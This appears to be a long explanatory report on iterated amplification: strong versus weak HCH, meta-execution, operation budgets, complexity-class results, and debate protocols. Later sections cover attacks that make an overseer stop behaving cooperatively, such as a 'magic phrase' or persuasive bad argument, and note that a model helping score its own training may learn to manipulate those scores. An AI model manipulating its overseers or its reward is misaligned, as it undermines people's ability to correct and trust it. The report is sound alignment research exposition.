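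In Vaniver's example, copies of Hugh prove the same lemma in different branches of the tree. Suppose the top agent gives the branches working on A and B a reference, @9, to a librarian who stores proofs. The A branch proves a useful lemma and sends it to the librarian, which produces a new version of the librarian, @10. The B branch still holds @9, the version without the lemma, so it proves the lemma again. To prevent this, the A branch must return @10 to the top agent, which must pass it to the B branch, and the B branch has to wait for it. With Zhu's shared memory, the B branch could find the lemma as soon as the A branch wrote it down. But then, as Christiano described with cell 40, somebody judging the act of writing would have to know who will read the entry later and how they will interpret it.

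Direct communication is also more limited in the functional version. An agent that receives a reference to @3 can write to @3 and will remember the exchange, but everyone else's reference to @3 still leads to an agent that doesn't remember it. Two agents also can't hold current references to each other. If the tenant's advocate learns of the landlord's advocate at @3, this creates a new version of the tenant's advocate, say @5. The landlord's advocate can then learn of @5, but this creates @6, and the agent at @5 has a reference only to @3.

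Zhu uses the shared memory to explain how people who don't know calculus could together design a rocket. Knowledge would build up in the memory, and the people would act as workers in a larger system, like ants in a colony. Zhu thinks weak HCH would find such a task difficult and is somewhat confused about how strong HCH would do it in detail. The functional version could imitate the shared memory by passing the latest edition of an immutable library with every message. Workers would then have to take turns, or somebody would have to merge the editions. Either requirement would affect speed and convenience more than what the system could eventually work out. According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, strong HCH can solve a far larger class of problems than weak HCH.

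### The operations of meta-execution

Christiano's most concrete version of strong HCH is meta-execution. It starts with an agent A that competently pursues some set of values, and aims to use many copies of A to build a more capable, more robust agent with the same values. Meta-execution combines the references to data from the previous section with references to agents. It also adds a level of indirection, in which the copies work out what A should do next instead of A deciding directly.

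The work begins with a message such as "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" A fresh agent receives this message and can see its text but not what lies behind the two references. At each step the agent has four options:

- Look: the agent follows a reference and sees one more message.
- Spawn: the agent creates a new agent and receives a reference to it.
- Send: the agent writes a message, which may include references to data and to other agents, and sees the reply.
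- Reply: the agent composes an answer for whoever asked and stops.

Christiano's earlier programming model had a single action, Query, that created an agent and asked it a question. Here, spawning an agent and sending it a message are separate actions, so an agent can send another message to any agent it already has a reference to. Christiano assumes that A is a program that the system can save and copy freely. Whenever an agent sees something and acts, the system stores the new version of the agent and keeps the old one.

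The first agent's reply determines what the whole system does, but this reply may consist of nested references, and a program has to turn it into an action by asking an agent simple questions. The program first asks what text the system should output, then what the first character is, what remains without that character, and what the character's numerical code is. To read the code, it asks whether the number is zero and whether it is odd or even. If the program halves the number, rounding down, after each odd-or-even answer, the letter R, whose code is 82, takes 15 questions. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question with anything else, the program asks it again. The program also asks which state the system should end up in, and can store this answer as it is because a state is also a message.

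### Budgets

Agents that can call one another freely could go on forever, so Christiano gives the first agent a budget, for example a billion operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation. The sender also gives part of its remaining budget to the recipient, which may return whatever it doesn't use. An agent with nothing left must reply at once, but it may use the reply to explain why it ran out and ask for more. In Ought's description of the same accounting, the caller, H, sets the most that a call may use, and the system later deducts what the call used.

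Suppose H has 20 operations and must decide which of two leases is safer for a tenant. Christiano lists no charge for spawning or replying, so both are free in this example:

| H's step | Cost to H | Handed over | Returned | H's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at #1, which contains two leases, #2 and #3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Spawn an agent, @1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Send to @1: "What are the tenant's risks in [#2]?" | 1 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
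| Send to @1: "What are the tenant's risks in [#3]?" | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Send to @3: "Please finish the lease." | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The helper who reads #2 spends five operations and returns three. The helper who reads #3 spends all eight, runs out near the end of the lease, and reports this to H. The report comes with @3, the version of the agent that has read most of the lease, and @3 finishes with two more operations. H then replies and returns the last operation to whoever asked the question. Altogether, H spent four operations and the helpers spent fifteen.

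Reading #3 took ten operations in total. If H had needed to start again with a new agent, H could have given it only three operations, because sending the message would have used one of the remaining four. H has to guess how many operations a subquestion will need before anyone has looked at the material, and agent references make a wrong guess less harmful.

Agents can use operations or pass them to helpers, but they can't create them, so the whole tree never uses more than the first agent received. This also limits the tree's depth. If the first agent divides a billion operations evenly among ten helpers, and each helper does the same with its share, then after eight layers each agent has fewer than ten operations, too few to call ten helpers.

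The rule works only because the budget is sent with the message rather than saved with the agent. Otherwise H could give an agent 1,000 operations, fork it ten times, and have 10,000. The budget also doesn't count thinking time. An agent that considers a message for an hour before replying uses the same budget as one that replies in a second, so the scheme needs a separate limit on how long each step may take.

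### When the agents are people

Nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it twice, which is a problem for anyone who wants to try strong HCH with human workers, as Ought did. A worker who has answered a question about a lease will remember the answer when a message meant for their earlier self arrives, and may no longer be available by then.

Ought's workaround is to save the workspace instead of the person. A reference such as @2 then stands for a written record, and whoever is free can use it to answer the next message, so different people may answer messages to the same reference. Ought accepts that anything the earlier worker thought but didn't write down is lost, and relies on the record to put each new worker in roughly the same frame of mind.

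A workspace with one field for the question and one for the reply has no room for a follow-up, so Ought turns it into a chronological log of what the worker saw and did. In the football example, the log contains a question from the parent workspace, the worker's subquestion about the length of the field, the reply, and then the follow-up about soccer. The follow-up is shown as coming from a different version of the parent, because the parent also changed when it received the reply.

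With this workaround, a reference to an agent is a reference to a record, with the understanding that somebody will continue it. This makes strong HCH possible with people but removes some of its benefits. The helper who read a long contract may have noticed that its tone was evasive, but the next worker won't know this unless it is in the log. Forks also become a weaker test, because if two people read the same notes on clause 12 and disagree, the cause may be a flaw in the notes or a difference between the two people.

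Editing widens the gap, because someone who had followed the workspace from the start would remember the overwritten parts and a newcomer would not. Ought suggests that this may not matter if each worker gets 15 minutes to make one change to the workspace and then leaves, instead of taking many actions in a row.

### A world that cannot be copied

Forking an agent is harmless because neither copy knows about the other, but a customer on the telephone cannot be forked. If the customer were an ordinary agent reference, @5, one worker could ask @5 for a delivery address while another told @5 that the order was cancelled. Each worker would expect a reply from somebody who had heard only their own message, but the real customer would hear both.

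Ought distinguishes questions that change the outside world from those that don't. Workers can look something up in Google or Wikipedia like any other stored data, as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time the problem takes. A conversation with a user changes with every message, and so does a computer that keeps its state for longer than a worker's 15 minutes. For these cases, Ought proposes the uncopyable token from the previous section. If the current token is &1, the reply to a message comes with its successor, &2.

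Suppose H holds &1, a reference to a customer, and wants to know which delivery day suits them. H gives &1 to a helper, who sends the question and receives "Thursday" together with &2. The helper must return &2 with the answer, or H can't continue the conversation, because H gave away its only way to reach the customer. Budgets work in much the same way, since H can no longer use the operations it gives to a helper, but losing operations is less serious than losing contact with the customer.

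Ought also describes a method that needs no tokens. The workers receive the question of what to write to the user next, with a reference, #1, to the transcript so far, so the question stays short however long the conversation becomes. The system sends the resulting message, adds the user's reply to the transcript, and runs the whole computation again. No worker contacts the user, so all of them can remain immutable. If the workers need to remember a plan between messages, the question can include a reference to the system's current state and ask for the next state. The question then has the same form as the opening question of meta-execution.

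The drawback is that this takes more computation. A conversation with ten outgoing messages requires ten complete computations, while a helper with a token can ask the customer a question mid-computation and continue. Ought's persistent workspaces would reduce the difference, since the system could mark as stale only the parts that depend on the user's latest reply and reuse much of the rest.

### Whether H still has anything to do

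Agents that stay available may leave H with nothing to manage. Harth (2020) explains H's normal job in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*. Suppose training has produced M₈, which is already smarter than H. To answer a question too hard for M₈, H has to find subquestions that M₈ can answer and that together settle the original. If no such subquestions exist at some level of difficulty, or H isn't clever enough to find them, progress may stop there.

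With strong HCH there is an easier way. H can give M₈ the whole question, read the reply, and tell the same agent to continue. After fifty such messages, M₈ has worked on the problem for about fifty times as long, and H has only told it to keep going. A commenter on one of Christiano's posts pointed out that this removes splitting from the scheme altogether. H's split at the top is the only one carried out explicitly in a round of training, because the model has learned to imitate the results of all the splits below. Without that split, M₈ oversees the training of M₉, with more time to think than M₉ will have. The objection doesn't depend on introductions between agents, since H only needs to be able to consult one agent repeatedly.

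The commenter allowed that such a scheme might also work, and suggested that anyone who wants to keep the splitting could tell H not to hand over the whole question. But then strong HCH is no longer a plain improvement on weak HCH, because developers would be giving up some safety for each gain in ability. The commenter ended by asking whether they had missed something. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, an index of posts on the subject, lists only one comment under that post, so nobody had replied there.

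Weak HCH has a milder form of the same problem. H can already ask M₈ for notes, paste them into a new question and ask for more progress, which is how recursion simulates workers in sequence. But H at least has to handle the notes, and they must be short enough to copy. Strong HCH removes this limit, so the temptation grows with the length of the work.

In the post, Christiano gives a reason for H not to defer entirely to the latest model. He considers a version in which a single model is in training and also helps H score its answers. If H relies on the model for those scores, the model may learn to manipulate them, and the manipulated scores then reward further manipulation. He suggests that H sometimes judge without the model's help or consult an older version of it. An H who only types "continue" to the latest model can do neither, so H's independent judgement is worth keeping even when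 M₈ is the better thinker.

Instructing H is therefore a reasonable answer, but the instruction is hard to write. A developer could limit how many follow-ups an agent may receive, and a limit of zero would restore the one-question rule of weak HCH. But in the budget example, H sent @3 the message "Please finish the lease", a sensible follow-up on a task H had already split. That message would count the same under a message limit as the fiftieth "continue" sent to an agent that has the whole problem.

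## What each scheme can compute

Strong HCH can solve a far larger class of problems than weak HCH. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, makes this difference precise. Hubinger used it in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) to rank weak HCH, strong HCH and several rival schemes. Soon afterwards, he showed in a follow-up post that weak HCH can solve a larger class of problems than he had first shown.

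### Four classes of problems

In this field a problem is a whole family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given list is in alphabetical order. A complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources, measured against n, the length of the question. Hubinger's results for HCH involve four classes:

- P: some program answers in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
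- PSPACE: some program answers with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long it takes.
- EXP: some program answers in exponential time, meaning at most 2 raised to some fixed power of n.
- R: some program always stops with the right answer, with no limit on time or memory. These are the decidable problems. A famous problem outside R is whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

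Each class contains the one before it. Every PSPACE problem is in EXP, for example, because a program with limited memory has only exponentially many possible configurations and would loop forever if it repeated one. Mathematicians have proved that EXP contains problems outside P and R contains problems outside EXP. They generally expect PSPACE to differ from both P and EXP.

In Hubinger's proofs, H imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that is on one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. At every step, a table of rules uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, the next state and the direction in which the head moves. A Turing machine can run any ordinary program with at most a polynomial slowdown. A scheme that can simulate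 every Turing machine with polynomial memory can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, and the same reasoning applies to the other classes.

### What it means to access a class

Hubinger makes three assumptions:

1. H works in polynomial time, and so can reliably solve any problem in P but nothing harder.
2. The training procedure and the model can be as powerful as they need to be.
3. During training, H can use the model as an oracle, which means that H gets its answer in one step, however long that answer would take to work out.

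A scheme accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer every instance correctly. The strategy can differ between problems. For amplification, the optimally trained model is HCH, which Hubinger writes as M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q. H doesn't need to be able to check the model's answers, because it knows the model is optimal.

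By this standard, a model that imitates H working alone accesses only P. Anything beyond P comes from delegation.

### Sending the whole tape as text

Take a problem in PSPACE and a Turing machine that solves it with polynomial memory. Hubinger gives H two rules:

1. On receiving the original question, H asks the model what the machine will answer from its starting position, and returns the reply.
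2. On receiving a later position, H carries out one step of the machine. If the machine stops, H returns "accept" or "reject". Otherwise H asks the model about the new position and returns the reply.

A message describing a position contains the original question, the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and the tape to the left and right of it. Copying the tape takes the most time, but the tape is never longer than some fixed power of n, so H runs in polynomial time.

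We can prove that the answers are right by induction on the number of steps left. If the machine stops at the next step, H sees this directly. If the model is right about every position with i steps left, then H is right about every position with i + 1 steps left, because H does one step correctly and repeats the model's correct reply. The copies of H form a chain in which each makes a single call. The chain may be exponentially long, but it always ends, because every message describes a position one step closer to stopping.

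### Asking about one cell at one moment

A machine that runs for exponential time may fill exponentially many tape cells, too many for a message to hold. Hubinger therefore credited weak HCH with only PSPACE in his first post. A commenter on the post sketched a proof that weak HCH reaches EXP. Hubinger replied that he had been working on his own version of the proof, and agreed that he had understated what amplification could do.

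The solution is for a message to name one cell of the tape instead of including the whole tape. In the commenter's approach, H asks questions like "What is in cell c at time t?" The answer gives the symbol and, if the head is there, the state. Since the head moves at most one cell per step, the answer depends only on cells c − 1, c and c + 1 at time t − 1. A copy of H asks about those three cells, applies the machine's rules and replies. At time 0, the copy reads the answer from the original question.

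Consider a machine that tests whether a row of 1s has even length. It starts on the first 1 in the state "even". At each 1 it switches between "even" and "odd" and moves right, and at the first blank it accepts if the state is "even". For a row of two, the tape looks like this:

| Time | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, head in "even" | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 1, head in "odd" | blank |
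| 2 | 1 | 1 | blank, head in "even" |

When a copy is asked about cell 2 at time 2, it asks about cells 1, 2 and 3 at time 1. It learns that the head was on cell 1, over a 1, in the state "odd". The rules move the head right and switch the state, so the copy can reply "blank, head in 'even'" without knowing how long the row is.

The questions stay short even when the computation is enormous. If a machine runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, its tape is too long for anyone to write out, but the numbers t and c have at most 31 digits each.

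Hubinger's proof numbers cells by their distance from the head. H computes an upper bound on the machine's running time, asks what state the machine is in at that time, and answers accordingly. This works because a machine that has stopped stays in the same state. One rule needs a small fix. For a question about the cell the head has just left, the rule returns the symbol the head read there, but it should return the symbol the head wrote.

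The same strategy works in schemes where H scores the model's answers instead of providing answers to imitate. H works out an answer with the model's help, then scores the model's answer higher the closer it is to H's own. An identical answer scores best, so the optimally trained model is the same as before. Hubinger uses this to extend the result to approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling, for which earlier work had shown only NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

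### Keeping the tape in references

For a machine with no time limit, even the cell numbers may become too long to write. In strong HCH, H avoids numbering the cells by keeping the tape as two lists, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for those to the right, each starting with the nearest cell. A message then contains the original question, the state, the symbol under the head, and the references [#1] and [#2] to the two lists.

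To move the head right, H creates the list "the symbol just written, followed by [#1]" for the left side. H then examines #2, which shows the next symbol and a reference to the remaining cells. If #2 is the empty list, the next symbol is a blank. H sends the new position to another copy and returns the reply. Apart from copying the original question, this takes a few operations regardless of the tape's length. The same induction as before shows that the answer is correct for any machine that stops on every input, so strong HCH accesses R.

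Hubinger describes the tape as doubly linked lists, in which each cell refers to both its neighbours. Christiano's immutable terms can refer only to older terms, which rules out doubly linked lists. But singly linked lists are enough for the proof, so it also works in Christiano's design.

The proof uses only references to data, and no copy of H is consulted more than once. References to agents are therefore convenient but don't let HCH solve any further class of problems. Strong HCH also can't solve problems outside R when H is an algorithm and every chain of questions ends, because an ordinary computer could then do the work of all the copies. If the machine never stops, the chain of questions never ends and HCH has no definite answer.

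### What the calls cost

Suppose the machine runs for T steps. With references, the chain has about T calls. With questions about single cells, the final answer depends on one cell at time T, three at time T − 1, five at time T − 2 and so on, which gives

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2T + 1) = (T + 1)² distinct questions.

Many copies need the same answer. If each copy makes a separate call for it, the number of calls triples at every level, for a total of (3ᵀ⁺¹ − 1)/2.

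| Steps T | Calls in a chain with references | Distinct questions about cells | Calls if nobody reuses an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | 121 | 88,573 |
| 100 | about 100 | 10,201 | about 8 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1,002,001 | about 2 × 10⁴⁷⁷ |

The cell questions are useful only when the tape is too long to fit in a message. A machine that runs for 1,000 steps visits at most 1,001 cells, so it would be simpler to copy out their contents in a chain of about 1,000 calls. Weak HCH can't do this for a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and uses most of the cells it can reach, because the tape would not fit in a message.

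In the idealised training loop, the model reuses answers automatically because it learns one answer to each question, however many copies ask it. But each round adds only one layer of delegation, so with perfect imitation alone, either scheme needs about 1,000 rounds to follow a machine for 1,000 steps, and exponentially many for a problem that needs exponential time. A real model might need fewer rounds if it noticed a pattern in the answers, but the proofs don't show that it would.

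### A ceiling for weak HCH

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so each scheme might be able to compute more than he proved. For weak HCH with a deterministic H, there is a matching upper bound, assuming that no chain of subquestions returns to an earlier question and that no message in the tree is longer than some fixed power of n, the length of the original question.

Let N be the number of possible messages within that length. N is exponential, because each extra symbol multiplies the number of messages by the size of the alphabet. A computer can solve any problem that weak HCH solves as follows:

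1. Make a table with a row for every possible question, and leave all the answers blank.
2. Go through the rows. For each one, run H and look up in the table whatever H asks. If all the answers H needs are there, write down H's reply.
3. Repeat until a pass changes nothing.

Every pass except the last fills in at least one row, so there are at most N + 1 passes over N rows. This takes exponential time, even counting the work of H and the lookups. Weak HCH can therefore solve exactly the problems in EXP.

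The bound on weak HCH depends on the limit on message length. If each copy could instead work in time polynomial in the length of the message it received, messages could grow from level to level. Copies could then pass the machine's whole tape as text, adding a cell whenever the machine needed one, and weak HCH would access R without any references. Hubinger prevents this in a proof about a related scheme by having H return an empty answer to any message too long to comprehend. A worker with 15 minutes also can't comprehend messages beyond some length. If questions can be circular, the table method leaves the circular ones blank, and the bound no longer follows.

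The method is much older than HCH. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) studies Turing machines that can split into several processes. Each process reports "accept" or "reject" to its parent and then disappears. Some parents accept only if all their offspring do, and others accept if at least one does. Processes communicate only with their parent or offspring, as in weak HCH. Chandra and colleagues proved that such machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXP, using a table like the one above for one direction and questions about single tape cells for the other. Hubinger's corrected result, which came 39 years later, is close to this theorem.

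They also proved that the same machines, limited to polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. A computer can work through weak HCH's tree of questions one branch at a time, remembering only the current branch. If each branch has polynomially many messages, each of polynomial length, polynomial memory is enough. Limiting weak HCH to polynomially many layers of delegation therefore reduces what it can compute from EXP to PSPACE.

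Two games illustrate the difference. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes a game in which two players take turns writing down symbols for a polynomial number of moves, after which a judge picks the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. A tree of copies can solve it by asking, at each position, what happens after every possible move, and the tree needs no more layers than the game has moves. Checkers on an N by N board has no such limit on moves, and *Beyond NP* reports a 1984 proof that it is among the hardest problems in EXP. Weak HCH can still solve it if each message includes a count of the moves so far. A forced win never needs more moves than there are positions, and the count takes few digits to write even when it reaches the trillions.

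### Whether any real model could get there

A commenter under Hubinger's first post argued that results of this kind are bad news for the schemes:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. An optimally trained model would solve problems outside P.
3. So nobody can build the optimally trained model.
4. The existing arguments that these schemes are safe are about the optimally trained model.
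5. So those arguments don't show that any model somebody could build is safe.

The commenter noted that the second premise assumes PSPACE contains problems outside P, which is widely believed but unproven. Hubinger's correction removes the need for this assumption for amplification, because EXP is known to contain problems outside P.

Most of the replies were about the first premise. One person pointed out that an ordinary laptop can finish an exponential-time program if the question is short. P is defined by how running time grows with the size of the question, so it doesn't separate what is possible from what is impossible at any particular size. The objector answered that "can" meant "can in practice".

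Another reply treated the analysis as an analogy, in which P stands for whatever H can solve. The first premise then becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H cannot, which is much less plausible. The objector replied that the post does assume that humans can solve everything in P. If that is true and machines cannot go beyond P, machines can never solve a problem that humans can't. The defender took this as a reason to drop the assumption about humans. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that task is in P.

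On the fourth premise, the same defender argued that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, because a learning algorithm proven to converge under ideal conditions deserves more trust than one without such a proof, even though no real training run meets those conditions. Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum don't automatically carry over to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad for the schemes, but said they need guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

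That concession seems right, and the objection still largely holds as a point about safety arguments. Amplification could be useful despite the objection, since a model can be far more capable than H without solving every instance of an EXP problem. But a developer cannot use the proofs to predict how much more capable a real model would be.

Another gap in the definition of "accesses" is that a strategy for H only has to exist, so H may have a polynomial-time way to split up a problem and never find it. One commenter compared this to a program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs in constant time but can't be written without already having the proof. The defender also noted that Hubinger's copies of H trace a Turing machine step by step, which is not how anyone expects people to divide up a real task.

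### When part of the computation is human judgement

These proofs assume that the helpers are reliable. Another branch of complexity theory studies what a weak verifier can learn from a powerful helper, called a prover, that may give false answers. Its best-known theorem, from 1992, shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. The verifier rewrites the problem as equations over a finite set of numbers and tests them at random points.

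Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate, argued in 2025 that such theorems are relevant to AI safety only if they relativise. A theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can query the same black box without seeing how it works. Human judgement is such a black box. A person can say whether a clause in a lease is fair, but the method with equations might require an answer for a clause whose fairness has been set to 17, which is meaningless, so the method fails. Irving offers the requirement as a rule of thumb that might have exceptions, and says that meeting it doesn't make a scheme safe.

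Hubinger's strategies for HCH pass this test. When the machine's next step depends on a human judgement, the copy of H that carries out the step can make that judgement. In the version that asks about single cells, the copy must first collect the text to be judged, one symbol at a time, so the text must be short enough for one copy to read.

Even if provers may lie, a polynomial-time verifier can again decide everything in PSPACE when two provers argue for opposite answers, as in debate. This holds even with a black box involved. If the verifier and the provers can also question separate copies of each prover, none of which can see the others' answers, the verifier can decide everything in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time.

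With references, competing provers can handle every decidable problem. Irving calls this result silly, since no computer has unlimited memory and even a reference into unlimited memory could be too long to read. When a reader asked whether a dishonest prover could keep the verifier busy forever, Irving answered that the verifier's work stays within a fixed polynomial, although the provers may have to do unlimited work beforehand. He added that a dishonest prover can't force an honest one to do much more work than it would need against an honest opponent.

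Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether developers can count on competition, which requires two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements change. The verifier can then check a sample. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the number of judgements the verifier needs grows as 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. This protocol is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time.

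An average over a thousand opinions is robust in this sense, but a contract's validity isn't robust if one bad clause can void the contract, because the verifier might have to check every clause. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method with a black box works for all computations, so computations that aren't robust still need something like a second prover.

### What the honest side has to pay

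Irving describes both amplification and debate as ways to speed up the evaluation of large computations. Following every branch would take exponential work, but in a debate the opponents choose a single branch to examine. But in the original model of debate, the debaters had unlimited computing power, and the honest one might need exponentially many steps to make its case.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that require little computation from both the honest debater and the judge. In the simplest one, debater A carries out a computation of T steps and writes down every step, including predictions of what a human would say wherever the computation calls for judgement. Debater B points to one step that it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question, and decides the debate on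 the result. If A has made a mistake, B can find it by repeating the computation. If A has made no mistake, B cannot find a wrong step, however much computing power it has.

The honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. For 1,000 steps, T log T is about 10,000, compared with about a million distinct questions for weak HCH when it asks about single cells. This comparison leaves out constant factors. The tasks also differ, because HCH works out the answer from small pieces, while the debaters must each be able to run the whole computation and predict human judgements along the way.

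This protocol works only if the judge can look at one place in A's record without reading the rest. A second protocol doesn't need this. A states the machine's full configuration at the halfway point, B chooses the half that it says contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. A computation of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds. The judge has to read whole configurations, so the judge's time grows with the machine's memory. Weak HCH has the same limitation when it sends the whole tape as text.

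Human judges also disagree with one another. To handle this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have A predict a probability, such as a three-quarters chance that a rater will find a particular study flawed. If B disputes the prediction, the judge checks it against the answers of a sample of raters. The number of raters grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in human opinion can affect the final result. The method saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, and for some computations K is as large as T itself. Even for K = 1, where the number of judgements is constant, the published formula requires about 20 million samples if its logarithm is natural. The formula only has to make a proof work, so a practical protocol might need far fewer.

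A more basic limit is that T counts the steps of a version people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this version may be too long to write. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. A full record would have a million steps. The paper considers a recursive debate as a shortcut, in which A writes its 1,000 steps, B disputes one, and A expands only that one, for a total of 2,000.

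This works only if B knows which step to dispute. A dishonest A can divide the problem so that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and neither debater knows which. B may be sure the conclusion is wrong and still have to check every step in full, which takes the million steps that the recursion was meant to avoid. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A later protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), handles some problems that can only be split recursively, while bounding the debaters' computation. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), it covers a broader class than doubly-efficient debate but depends on a condition called stability, which limits how easily small changes in the parts of an argument can overturn its conclusion. Irving adds that A must know how to correctly answer the claims it makes, and that both debaters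 must have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If A is the stronger model, he expects it to find arguments that B cannot defend against.

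## Limits on how much one agent sees

Christiano also proposed deliberately shrinking the amount H can read in one step, which this report has so far treated as an obstacle. The less H reads at once, the less likely H is to encounter something that misleads it. If the limit is tight enough, developers can list every input H could receive and check H's response to each one in advance.

### Attacks on H

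Tricks, threats and persuasive bad arguments can make people behave surprisingly badly. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively towards the person it is talking to. Cooperative behaviour, which he also calls corrigible, includes being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions.

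A model that learns to imitate H will fall for the attacks that work on H. Such attacks can arise without anyone intending them, because a training process that searches hard for outputs H approves of may find some that H approves of for bad reasons. Voting among several copies of H reduces random errors but doesn't prevent this problem, because a message that misleads one copy misleads them all.

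Security amplification means using an agent to build a version of it that is significantly harder to attack. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly. If each round of amplification multiplied this difficulty, and distillation preserved the gain, attacks would eventually be too hard to find in practice, even if the agent became no more capable. The method addresses only H's own weaknesses, not those that training adds.

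The proposal is to split queries until the pieces are too simple to be dangerous. Suppose H can answer any query by dividing it into simpler ones, down to basic queries that nobody can divide further. Let k₀ be the complexity of the most complex basic query, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack that works on H. The hope is that k₀ < kᴬ. For example, if the shortest attack on H took 20 words and copies of H could do everything in five-word pieces, no copy would see an attack. The limit has to cover everything that one copy sees, including replies from helpers, because an attack can arrive in a reply as easily as in a question.

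### A sentence taken apart

Christiano's simplest example is a magic phrase. Suppose that H fails badly on seeing the words "not playing solitaire", and that nobody knows about this weakness. Someone then sends the system the message "Anna is not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, where messages contain references, no worker has to read it:

| What one worker sees | What the references stand for |
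|---|---|
| "The string with list of characters [#1]" | The letters and spaces of the message |
| "The sentence with list of words [#2]" | Five words, each held by a copy of H who has seen only that word |
| "The assertion that [#3] satisfies property [#4]" | Anna, and what the message claims about her |
| "Does not satisfy the property [#5]" | The property of playing solitaire |
| "Is currently performing action [#6]" | The action of playing solitaire |

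A worker who opens single characters can tell a letter from a space, so the workers can group letters into words without anyone reading two words together. The workers who hold the words can answer questions about them, such as whether a word is a name, and other workers build up the meaning from those answers. If the user then asks whether Anna is free to talk, the workers can reason about what she is doing without bringing the three dangerous words together.

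The phrase could still appear if a worker wrote it in a message by chance. Christiano suggests that workers vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't make them write any particular unusual phrase. The attacker then has to create a situation in which the workers are likely to write the phrase themselves. If the magic phrase is as common as "one more", Christiano accepts that the method fails, because H was not secure enough to start with.

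Splitting every message letter by letter would be slow. Repeating the process over several rounds reduces the work, because workers can divide a long message into sentences and pass whole sentences to a model that earlier rounds have made more secure.

A bad argument that H finds convincing is a harder case, because somebody has to evaluate it however little each worker reads. Workers could ask an abstract question, such as whether [#1] follows from [#2] and [#3], and then review the steps that led to the answer. But an argument might convince H at first, again when H reviews the evaluation, and at every further level of review. Finding an attack would then never become harder than finding that argument, however many rounds were run. Christiano could not construct a plausible example, and he was unsure whether an argument that survives so much review should count as unreasonable.

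He later added a note to the proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that meta-execution alone clearly couldn't work.

### Hiding the question

References can hide the data in a question, but in the list and lease examples the first worker still read the question itself. An attacker who wrote the question could therefore reach H directly. Meta-execution prevents this with a level of indirection, always giving the first worker the same opening message about state [red] and input [blue]. The workers reach the user's question through [blue] and open it a piece at a time.

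To work out what this level adds, a reader named Liam Donovan compared it with a version in which the tree starts from the specific question. He asked whether references and delegation mainly add capability, while indirection mainly adds security. This distinction helps explain the purpose of indirection, but it isn't clean, because references also keep dangerous material inside the data away from H, and Christiano expects the same mechanism to provide both capability and security. Indirection extends that protection to the one message that would otherwise reach H as plain text.

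### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the alignment researcher William Saunders (2018) treats how much H sees as an important choice between two kinds of overseer, his word for the person in H's role. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, may read as much of the input as time allows, and can accept any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer receives only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else on by reference.

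Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders converts these sizes into the amount H could see at once:

| Type of input | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
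| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The figures for typical English are higher because each word is partly predictable from the words before it. They are based on less than three bits of information per word, which implies a lot of predictability.

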